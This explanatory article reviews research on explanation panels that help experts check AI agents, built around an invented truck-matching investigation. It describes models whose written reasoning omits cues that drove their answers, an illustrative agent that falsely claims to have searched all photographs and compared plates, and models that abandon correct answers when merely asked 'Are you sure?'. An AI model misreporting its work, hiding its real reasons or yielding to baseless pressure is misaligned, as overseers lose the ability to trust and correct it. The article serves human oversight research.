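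Wording that expresses uncertainty should work better when it matches the model's confidence than when it is added at random. Steyvers and colleagues examined this with 301 people. Those who read a model's ordinary explanations could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60), while the model's own probabilities separated them much better (0.75 to 0.78). Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

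Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence. They simulated a well-matched display by keeping only judgements where the wording matched the model's probability. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. The workers judging incomes had the same difficulty.

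### Sets of answers and highlighted words

Two large experiments on conformal sets suggest different conclusions. Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for less than a quarter of a second, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the lists so that both types contained the right answer about equally often.

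People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on every task. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which a fixed list of three cannot do. But the model's first choice alone was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, and it was also more accurate than people with conformal sets on the name task.

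Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 600 people to label 16 images each. On familiar images, showing people conformal sets worked no better than showing the model's top prediction or top ten predictions with their probabilities, and sometimes worked worse. The sets had some advantage on damaged images, where those probabilities had become unreliable.

Differences in design could explain the results. Participants in the first trial chose among 10 or 20 labels and saw sets that averaged fewer than three. Those in the second chose among 1,000 labels and sometimes saw very long sets. The alternative display in the second experiment also included probabilities, which were well calibrated on the familiar images. A set of two trucks is likely to help the investigator because she can compare them side by side, but a set of thirty is little better than the original search.

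A panel can also show uncertainty for parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations between pieces of information, and for the whole output. Showing token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Showing uncertainty for relations or the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

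Showing relation-level uncertainty also had an unwelcome effect. People clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Similarly, if the panel underlines one doubtful character in a number plate, the investigator may assume the agent read the others correctly, even though she could compare the whole plate in a few seconds.

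## What can be checked in an agent's stated reasoning, steps and sources?

Next to the 92%, the investigator's panel may show a sentence from the agent: "I searched all 4,000 photographs, compared the number plates and the dent in the driver's door, and found the truck from photograph A in photograph B, taken at 23:40." She can count the photographs the agent opened and look up the time in the file, but she can't tell from the sentence alone whether the dent affected the match.

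### Rationale, action record and evidence

Panels often present three kinds of material together:

| | In the truck example | Where it comes from | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "I compared the dents" | The language model writes it | Compare it with the other two, or rerun the model on a changed input |
| Action record | The vehicle matcher ran on two cropped images with a threshold of 0.85 | The software that runs the tools logs it | Repeat the step with the same files and settings |
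| Evidence | The photographs and the camera's log | Sources outside the agent | Open them |

An expert can check the action record and the evidence without trusting the agent's words, as long as the agent did not write that record or evidence. If the language model lists its own steps afterwards, that list is part of the rationale, even if it looks like a log. A line that the agent quotes from a camera log is also part of the rationale, so the panel should fetch the line directly from the log.

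### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a rationale by asking a model the same question with and without a cue that favours one answer. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful rationale should mention the cue. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models can leave such cues out of their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic found that models trained to reason at length can also leave out cues they used.

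Suppose photograph B is named "suspect_truck_2.jpg". The agent could match the trucks because of that name and then write a convincing paragraph about dents. The investigator could not tell this from the paragraph, but the panel could test for it by renaming the file and running the comparison again.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, describe similar findings for vision-language models. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) found that misleading text influenced models even when the image was enough to answer the question, and that some models revealed this influence in their reasoning more than others. Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given.

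Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations help predict how the models will answer related questions. The investigator can therefore use the rationale to decide what to test first, even though it may omit the reason for this match.

### What would a missing source have changed?

An agent may have a photograph but not the camera's log, and assure the investigator that the photograph is enough. Javadov and colleagues tested this kind of claim on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5:

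1. They gave the model one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked a question.
2. In the same reply, the model had to state what it would answer with both inputs, and whether the one it had was sufficient.
3. In a separate run, they supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed.

The models assigned genres to 300 films and answered 55 questions about driving scenes. For the driving questions, the researchers split six camera views into two sets of three. The models also solved two kinds of mathematical problem, each available as text and as a picture with the same information. The table shows the median across models and available inputs.

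| Task | Model predicted a change | Answer actually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and available input, answers changed more often than the model predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

The figure for films is high partly because adding a single genre counted as a change. With a looser measure, it was still 62.9%. The prompt may also have encouraged models to predict no change, because it described repeating the current answer as normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that remark for two models, the predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all alternative wordings they tried, the actual rate still exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of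 64 comparisons. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but two small ones gave much the same results with it.

The models' warnings were far more informative on driving scenes than on films. On films, models called their input insufficient about 12% of the time, and the answer then changed in 77.6% of cases, only slightly more than the 70.1% overall. They also gave no warning for 86% of the answers that changed. On driving scenes, they gave a warning for 58.6% of the answers that changed, but the driving results come from only 55 questions. Even if the agent tells the investigator that the photograph is enough, the panel should fetch the camera's log and run the analysis again.

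The driving scenes also show that a rationale can be better at locating evidence than at explaining an answer. People had marked which camera view supported each answer. When models had all six views and claimed that only one set of three would have been enough, they named the set with the marked view 97.3% of the time. When the researchers tested each set alone and only one reproduced the model's answer, that set included the marked view 86.9% of the time. The models' claims matched the human annotation more often than their behaviour did. An investigator could use such a claim to find the right camera, but she should not take it as a report of what the model relied on.

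### Reasoning about small differences

*SPD-Faith Bench* is closer to the truck match, because models have to compare two pictures in it. It contains 3,000 pairs that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. In one test, the researchers ask a model whether the two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different, so a model that answers "yes" both times contradicts itself.

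GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which contain more objects. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 16.5% to 37.5%. The researchers suggest that models guess when they cannot detect a difference. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs, including MiniCPM-V-2.6, which went from 23.0% to 10.9%. On pairs with several differences, MiniCPM-V-2.6 detected that anything had changed only 31.2% of the time. It may have been consistent on the hard pairs because it missed the difference and treated the pictures as the same in both answers.

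A panel could run this test by querying the agent separately on whether the trucks are the same and whether they are different. Contradictory answers would be a good reason to distrust the rationale, but consistent answers would be weak evidence that the match is right.

For pairs of pictures with two to five differences, the researchers also compared the models' reasoning with the actual differences. GLM-4.5V did best, noticing a difference in 92.5% of pairs, but its reasoning scored only 58.3 out of 100 for agreement with the pictures. GPT-4o noticed a difference in 82.0% and scored 39.3. This score is called "faithfulness" in the benchmark, but it measures whether the reasoning is accurate, not whether the model used it to reach its answer. A model can correctly describe the dents on two trucks and still match the trucks by their logos. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer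 ones may do better.

### Showing the reasoning to an expert

Showing more of the reasoning may not help an expert judge it, just as longer explanations did not help the readers Steyvers and colleagues tested.

Too much text can also hide the parts worth checking. Twelve people tried *HiLSVA*, the agent system for scientific visualisation, and some of the experts among them complained that its output was long and did not highlight what mattered. In response, its developers redesigned it to hide intermediate reasoning and tool calls and show concise results. Hiding the reasoning makes sense because an expert can't verify it by reading it. The tool calls are more useful to her, so a panel should keep them one click from the result.

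### Linking a result to its data and method

*Provenance* is the record of the data, methods, parameters and steps that produced a result. Lee and colleagues propose a dashboard that attaches this record to every chart, along with the agent's assumptions and the checks it ran. In their example, an expert asks how a city's air quality differed in July, then selects the monitoring stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent adds a comparison of pollutants and highlights nitrogen dioxide. She can open the record behind that chart to find out why, without searching through the conversation.

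Each part of the record can reveal a different fault. The data subset might show that a highway station was offline for half of July, and the method might show that the agent compared peaks when the analyst wanted averages. Designers can automate some checks, for example by requiring a warning whenever a result falls below a set level of reliability. Lee and colleagues argue that fixed program rules should enforce mandatory checks, because an agent might misinterpret a written instruction.

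In HiLSVA, comparing the planned steps with the executed ones can reveal a step that the agent skipped or changed. The system also saves the state of the visualisation software after each step, so an expert who doubts a result can return to an earlier step, change one setting and continue from there. In one case, the agent tried three settings for drawing the air flow in a simulated tornado. The user preferred the second and restored it, with all its parameters, in one click.

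In an analysis that a person and an agent share, the record also has to show who did what. *WidgetVA* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats each chart as a *widget* with a state, such as its data, filters and current selection. Actions change this state, and queries only read it. Every action adds a node to a branching graph, which marks the person's actions differently from the agent's and lets the user return to any earlier point. If the investigator limits a map to one evening and later forgets, the graph can show that she set the filter herself.

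### Right answers without supporting steps

An agent can give a correct answer without having done the analysis. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,124 tasks that gives three scores. The answer score measures whether the conclusion is right. The trace score measures how many of the required steps the agent carried out in a suitable order, with credit for accepted alternatives. The state score is the share of conditions that the final display meets, such as having the right regions selected.

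The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's scores out of 100 on tasks with one chart, where the question was clear but the agent had to work out how to answer it. Two people did a sample of the tasks for comparison.

| | Answer | Trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 56.4 | – | – |
| Tools only | 63.7 | 49.1 | 39.0 |
| Tools organised as widgets | 76.3 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| Widgets and suggested workflows | 80.7 | 73.0 | 62.4 |
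| People | 79.4 | 76.1 | 64.6 |

Without tools, the model could not filter or select anything, but it still scored 56.4. If a panel showed only these answers, an expert could not tell which came from analyzing the data. A record of the agent's actions would let her see immediately that it had taken no steps.

A low trace or state score does not prove that an answer is unsupported. People also scored lower on state than on answers, perhaps because they read what they needed from the chart without leaving it in the expected condition. The scores require reference steps prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues had eight annotators for this, but nobody will have prepared a reference for the investigator's question, so she would have to judge whether the recorded steps were enough.

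### Reading exact values from a chart

An agent that reads a chart as a picture has to estimate the height of each bar. The software that drew the chart holds the exact numbers in a *specification*, a structured file that also lists the colours, labels and axis ranges. In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools to read this file, zoom in, hide lines and select points. To check a claim that one bar is taller than another, the agent can compare the two numbers, and an expert can repeat the comparison.

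They tested this on 500 charts with 6,706 yes-or-no questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 77.8% correctly from the picture alone, 80.2% when it could also read specifications, and 80.6% when it could use the other tools as well. Reading specifications helped more with vertical bar charts, where accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.3%. With the full set of tools, the accuracy of the smallest of four Qwen models fell from 94.8% to 87.0%.

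The gains may be modest because the agent did not have the original specification. It redrew each chart from a picture and then read the specification of its own copy. If it mistook a bar of 45 for 40 while redrawing, it would later read back exactly 40. An exact number is therefore good evidence only if the specification comes from the program that plotted the original data, so a panel should show which file the number came from.

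The investigator could use this method on a timeline of sightings or a chart of trucks per hour. It can't help with the truck match itself because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a photograph has no specification, or structured record of its contents, to check the agent's reading against.

### Tracing a sentence to a document

For text, a panel can link each sentence of an answer to a source. *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) lets intelligence analysts sort documents into piles and ask a language model about each pile. After the model answers, the analyst can press a Link button. The software then compares the sentences in the answer with those in the documents and underlines the pairs with the most similar meaning.

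Because the software makes these links afterwards, they do not show which sentences the model used. A linked sentence may also be similar to a claim without supporting it. For example, "Police charged the driver" and "Police cleared the driver" are similar but contradict each other. The links can still help an analyst verify the answer, because she can follow them to the source and judge the claims for herself. This fits Fok's argument that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

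VisPile also extracts short facts from the documents, such as who knows whom, and treats a fact as better supported if more documents contain it. This can mislead when the documents are not independent, because ten newspapers that reprint one mistaken agency report would count as ten sources.

Six professional analysts from the US intelligence community each spent an hour using the system with 845 short news reports about a fictional kidnapping. All six were concerned about whether they could trust and understand the system. "The trust is never there for me at the start," one said. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, invented the meaning of an acronym for one analyst and gave another inconsistent answers. It also failed to report a fact that a third analyst knew was in the reports.

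Three of the six analysts used Link to check facts. Coscia and Endert conclude that traceability is vital, and the analysts' comments support this. But the analysts mainly tried the features that saved them from reading, and a link helps only someone who reads the source. Links also start from what the model wrote, so they cannot reveal what it left out, as the missing fact shows. The analyst found the answer with another button, which searches the whole collection for related documents.

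### Liking a record and finding errors with it

People who try these systems tend to like the records. HiLSVA's twelve participants rated its step records 4.92 out of 5 on average for helping them understand what the system did, and all of them gave the top score to being able to return to earlier steps. Lu and colleagues had twelve researchers explore the same data with two agents, only one of which could read chart specifications. The researchers did not know which one it was, and eleven preferred it. They rated their preferred agent 4.5 out of 5 for citing correct values.

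Such ratings do not show that people catch more errors. A participant can give an agent the top rating for correct values without checking any of them. The HiLSVA sessions offered little chance to test whether participants would catch errors, because the developers saw no invented values or data fields in the logs, and participants answered 98% of the questions about the data correctly. The developers do not present their questionnaire as a full test of whether users' trust was justified.

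The participants' choices also suggest that people can like a record without using it. For their last task, they could choose how much to supervise the agent, and seven of the twelve chose the most autonomous setting. That may have been sensible because the system had served them well, but a record can only help users catch mistakes if they open it.

### Tracing the truck claim

Suppose the investigator does open the record behind the truck match. She can take the agent's sentence apart and compare each claim with the log and the files. The details here are invented:

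| The agent's claim | What the log and files contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| It searched all 4,000 photographs | 3,640 files opened and 360 failed | False. The match may be right, but the agent could have missed other sightings |
| It compared the number plates | The plate reader found seven characters in A and none in B | False. There was nothing to compare |
| It compared the dents | The matcher received pictures of both whole trucks | Unknown. She would have to remove the dent and rerun the matcher |
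| Photograph B dates from 23:40 | The file gives 23:40, taken from the phone's clock | The agent read the file correctly, but the clock could be wrong |
| It is 92% confident | The matcher gave a similarity score of 0.92 | This is not the share of such matches that are right |

Finding the first two errors required no access to the model's internals. The panel could make these comparisons automatically and mark the false claims in the agent's sentence, so she would not have to search the log. She cannot check the claim about the dent this way, because the log shows what went into the matcher but not which features decided the score. For that she needs an edited photograph, as in explanation-driven counterfactual testing.

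She still does not know whether it is the same truck because, as Lee and colleagues warn, a traceable analysis can be wrong. Even if every step had run as planned and the agent had described each one truthfully, the matcher could have scored two different trucks from the same fleet at 0.92.

So she opens both photographs at full size. The plate in B is too blurred for the software to read, but she can read the last two digits, and they match the plate in A. The company owns 39 other trucks of this kind. If the last two digits of their plates are random, the chance that at least one of those trucks shares them is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. She now has better evidence than the agent gave her, but not yet enough to put this truck at the scene.

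## How can a panel help an expert challenge an output?

The investigator now suspects that the agent matched the truck by a logo that forty trucks carry. If she can only click "reject", the match disappears and nobody finds out whether she was right. To challenge the match, she needs grounds she can state, a way to test them, a system that responds to the test result, and a record of the outcome. Researchers have mostly studied these parts separately.

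### Stating a testable objection

A panel can test an expert's objection when the objection names a feature and predicts what would happen without it, as in "The agent would not have matched these trucks without the logo." An objection like "This match looks wrong" doesn't give the panel anything specific to test.

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps people make a vague remark precise. The user types what she concludes from a chart, and a language model rewrites it in a fixed format, leaving blanks where she was unclear. One user looked at a model of diabetes and wrote that blood pressure contributes to the disease's progression "in most patients". The tool rephrased this as a comparison between two patient counts and drew a second chart, which showed that the claim was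 wrong.

In a trial with 25 people, those who had missed an error in the original chart noticed it in the new one 56% of the time. The trial had no comparison group, so a second look at the old chart might have helped too. The tool checks only whether someone has read an explanation correctly, so a correct reading of an unfaithful explanation would pass.

Experts can often find grounds for challenging an agent's output in its plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Adding the what-if questions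 brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so designers should not choose questions by how helpful users find them.

For the truck match, the panel could prompt the investigator to state what must be true for the agent to be right. She might answer that few other trucks look like this one and that the phone's clock was correct, and she can test both claims.

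### Judging before the answer appears

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can simply accept an answer. Hospitals use it in the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- *Update:* people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
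- *Wait:* the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *On demand:* the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants, all crowd workers, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers the meals where the AI was wrong.

| Group | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's mistake | Made another mistake |
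|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people who never saw the AI did much better. Across all meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing, 56% with immediate explanations and 42% without AI. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, and this loss almost cancelled the gain.

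Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to others, at least on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. A panel that tests well with keen volunteers may therefore help a tired investigator less.

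Results in medicine are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Half of the physicians made their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

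Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their unassisted judgements had stayed about as good as before, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. This may be because their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly.

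The last block is an extreme case, because the AI was wrong every time and the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and their pictures. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another case in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Having the expert judge first is worth including for important matches, mainly because it preserves her independent judgment, but designers should not count on it to catch errors.

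If the investigator's queue contains only pairs that the agent matched, she knows the agent's answer before the panel reveals it. The panel would have to mix in pairs that the agent considered and rejected. Reviewing these takes her more time but can also reveal missed matches.

### Evidence for and against each possibility

Tim Miller argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that decision-support systems should supply evidence for and against each of several hypotheses the expert is considering, instead of recommending an answer and then justifying it. He called this approach *evaluative AI*. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to photographs of skin, giving evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

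Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure evidence by its *weight*. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*,

weight = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. In this invented example, both photographs show the same logo, but only the truck in A has a warning light on its roof:

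| Evidence | Same truck or any other truck? | Same truck or another from the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Logo agrees | log (0.95 / 0.05) = +2.94 | log (0.95 / 0.95) = 0 |
| Roof light missing in B | log (0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25 | log (0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25 |
| Total | +0.69 | −2.25 |

The evidence doubles the odds of a match if the alternative is any truck on the road, but divides them by 9.5 if the alternative is another truck from the same company. A panel that only recommends "same truck" would not show this difference. Adding the weights of the pieces of evidence assumes that they are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, which often isn't true.

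Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses. People who saw its recommendation with the supporting evidence agreed with it on 74% of the houses it got wrong and 82% of those it got right, a gap of 8 points. People who saw evidence about all three prices, but no recommendation, agreed with it on 53% of the wrong ones and 76% of the right ones. This gap was 22 points, so their agreement was a better sign that the model was right. They also took no longer to decide.

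A separate group saw the evidence for the model's answer but not the answer itself. Their gap was under 5 points because they rejected 41% of the right answers. Withholding a recommendation is not enough if people can't tell what the evidence is about.

Evidence can also mislead. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose medium. An investigator would face the same problem if the strongest evidence on her list came from a faulty plate reader.

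Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a subtler effect in a study with 290 people who looked for themes in sets of words. They separated how well people discriminate from how much evidence they demand. In truck terms, let *H* be the share of true pairs that the investigator calls the same and *F* the share of false pairs that she calls the same. The function *Z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%). Then

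*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) measures discrimination, and

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)] measures the threshold for saying "same".

If she accepts 84% of true pairs and 16% of false ones, *d′* is about 2 and *c* is 0. If a recommendation raises these rates to 93% and 31%, *d′* is still about 2, but *c* falls to −0.5. She distinguishes trucks as well as before but accepts nearly twice as many false pairs.

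Benk and Miller saw this kind of shift in every group that received a recommendation, and it was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Letting people explore alternatives beside the recommendation did not prevent it. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those without AI. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination but did not protect against the shift.

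A lower threshold was not necessarily worse in this task, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and people without AI had been very strict. It would be worse for an investigator if a false match did more harm than a missed one.

Exploring the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. At 48.5 seconds each, eight million pairs would take over 100,000 hours. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. The agent therefore has to pick the pairs worth examining, but the panel can show the evidence on each one before the verdict.

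### When explanations disagree

*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) puts several explanations of one model side by side. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified the movements of fishing vessels from nine features, such as speed and distance from port, with 97% accuracy.

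The display compares four sources:

- Rules extracted from the trees, 9,515 in all after cleaning.
- TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to divide a prediction among the features.
- KernelSHAP, which estimates such a division by querying the model from outside.
- LIME, which changes the input slightly many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

The four explanation methods mostly agreed where a feature had a strong effect. For example, all of them linked high speed to forward movement. But TreeSHAP showed a nearly straight path as evidence *against* forward movement, while the other three showed it as evidence in favour. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues sided with the majority, because a vessel moving forward should have a fairly straight path.

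That argument concerns whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. The model may have learned an odd rule about straight paths, so the method that looks wrong could be the accurate one. Three methods can also share a fault. A better way to settle the disagreement would be to vary the path's curvature, keep the other features realistic, and see how the prediction changes.

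The case study shows how a conflict between explanations can give an expert grounds to challenge an output, but it had no participants, so it does not show that experts notice such conflicts or resolve them well. If an attention map highlights a truck's door but covering the door does not change the output, the panel should show the conflict and offer another test. It should not average the two results, because that would hide the most useful information.

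Explanations can also complement each other without conflicting. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, recommend pairing a counterfactual with a list of each feature's contribution. A patient who sees only that cholesterol contributed most to her predicted risk may wrongly conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual could show that she would need to change both her blood pressure and how much she exercises. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested these pairings with users.

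### Changing a step or an argument

HiLSVA lets an expert return to a step, change it and continue from there. Similarly, if the phone's clock was twenty minutes slow, the investigator should be able to correct the time of photograph B and have the agent redraw the route without searching all 4,000 photographs again. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions helped people verify and steer the results.

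Argument-based systems let experts edit the reasons behind an output. In *Argumentative Large Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Freedman and colleagues proposed one for checking written claims. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the strengths. In one formula, two supporting arguments with strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂ have a joint strength of 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂). The claim's strength then moves from its starting value towards 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance.

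In the truck match, suppose the claim "same truck" starts at a strength of 0.5. The logo supports it with a strength of 0.8 and the two readable plate digits with 0.5. Their joint strength is 0.9, which raises the claim to 0.95. The investigator then objects to relying on the logo because forty trucks carry it, and gives this objection a strength of 0.9. This cuts the logo's strength by 90%, to 0.08. The joint support falls to 0.54 and the claim to 0.77.

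She can see exactly how her objection changed the result, which is rarely possible in a chat with an agent. But 0.77 is not a probability, and somebody chose every strength in the calculation. The arguments explain the answer faithfully only if the formula determines it. If a separate vehicle matcher compared the trucks and a language model added the arguments afterwards, editing the arguments would change the display but not correct the matcher's mistake.

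### When the agent gives way too easily

Challenging an output is useless if the system accepts every objection or none. In a 2023 experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged language models' answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell. Current models may do better, but the "tunnel vision" that Worring and colleagues describe includes the same fault.

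Suppose 20% of the agent's matches are wrong, and when an investigator objects, the agent withdraws 80% of the wrong matches and 50% of the right ones. If she objected to 100 matches, it would withdraw 16 wrong ones and 40 right ones. A withdrawal would therefore raise the chance that a match was wrong only from 20% to 29%, but the investigator might take it as proof that she was right.

Developers can measure how an agent responds to objections before they release a panel. On pairs whose correct answers they know, they can give the agent an objection with no reason ("I doubt it"), one with a true and relevant reason, and one with a false reason, such as a claim that two identical plates differ. A useful agent changes its answer mainly after the true reason. It should check the false reason against the photographs and explain why it disagrees.

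The panel can also keep the investigator's opinion out of the test. She enters her objection in the panel, which turns it into an edited photograph and sends this to the matcher in a new conversation, with the original neutral question. The agent doesn't see her doubt, so it can't give way to it. The new conversation also avoids the opposite problem, measured by Zhu and colleagues, in which models repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation.

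### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explanation panels, and both concern systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

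In the truck case, Article 14 would concern the investigator, and Article 86 would concern the truck's owner or driver. Whether either applies depends on whether the use is on the Act's high-risk list, which includes some police tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence. Neither article specifies a way to test an objection, so a panel could display an explanation and an override button and still give the investigator no way to find out whether she should override the output.

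The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment postponing the high-risk duties had entered into force that month. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but relies on the same list.

### The truck match from first look to recorded objection

The investigator can combine these designs in one sequence, here with invented results:

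1. *Judge first.* The panel shows her photographs A and B in a queue that also contains rejected pairs. She answers "cannot tell" and notes that the last two plate digits agree.
2. *Inspect both crops.* The panel reveals the agent's answer, "same truck", and enlarges the regions that a map highlighted. Both show a white door with the company's logo. She objects that any truck in the fleet would look like this.
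3. *Delete the matched region and ask again.* The panel covers the door in photograph B and runs the comparison 20 times. The matcher answers "same truck" 6 times.
4. *Compare with an unedited rerun.* On the original photographs, it answers "same truck" 19 times out of 20. With a patch of road of the same size covered instead, it does so 18 times.
5. *Record the objection.* The panel saves her first judgement, her grounds, the edited pictures and the counts. It marks the match as unresolved, along with the part of the route that depends on it.

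| Step | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | What she concluded without the agent's answer | Whether the trucks are the same |
| Inspect both crops | That the highlighted evidence fits the whole fleet | Whether the matcher used it |
| Delete the door | That the matcher often gives another answer without it | Whether it would have done so anyway |
| Rerun unedited | That chance does not explain the change, and the patch of road makes general damage an unlikely cause | Whether the logo, the dent or the door's shape mattered |
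| Record the objection | What she doubted and how she tested it | Whether she was right to doubt it |

If the matcher had still returned "same truck" 18 times with the door covered, the match would not have depended on the door, and her objection would have failed as she stated it. The logo might still have mattered if it also appears on the tailgate, so she could cover both. If the *unedited* photographs had produced "same truck" only 11 times out of 20, the answer would have been too unstable to rely on, regardless of the result with the door covered.

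The agent still has to identify the truck by looking for evidence that separates it from the other 39, such as a picture from a nearby traffic camera that shows the whole plate legibly. If it finds one and the plate matches, the agent was right about the truck, and the investigator was also right that its earlier evidence was too weak. The record should therefore have separate fields for whether the match was correct and whether the objection was justified. Otherwise, developers who learn from these records would count a sound challenge as a mistake.

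### A fair trial of the panel

A trial should use investigators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed had relied on lay people or crowd workers, and about a third had simulated the AI. The researchers could photograph a real fleet, so that they know which truck is in every picture, and run the actual agent on those photographs. They would then assign each investigator at random to one of four groups:

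- *Photographs only*, without any AI.
- *No explanation:* the agent's answer and confidence.
- *Uninformative explanation:* a panel that looks the same as the real one and takes as long to use, but highlights a random part of the truck and reports rerun counts from a different pair.
- *Challenge panel:* the full sequence, with real results.

The photographs-only group matters because, in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing no longer looked like a success when compared with having no AI. The uninformative panel serves the same purpose as the shuffled explanations in the insulin study, and it also shows whether people do better when something slows them down. After the trial, the researchers would have to tell this group what they had seen.

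The set of pairs needs planted errors, preferably real mistakes by the agent, since invented ones may be easier to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that offers a model. They gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, followed by 40 in which 12 suggestions were wrong. Starting with a run of correct suggestions imitates the way people come to trust a tool at work. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

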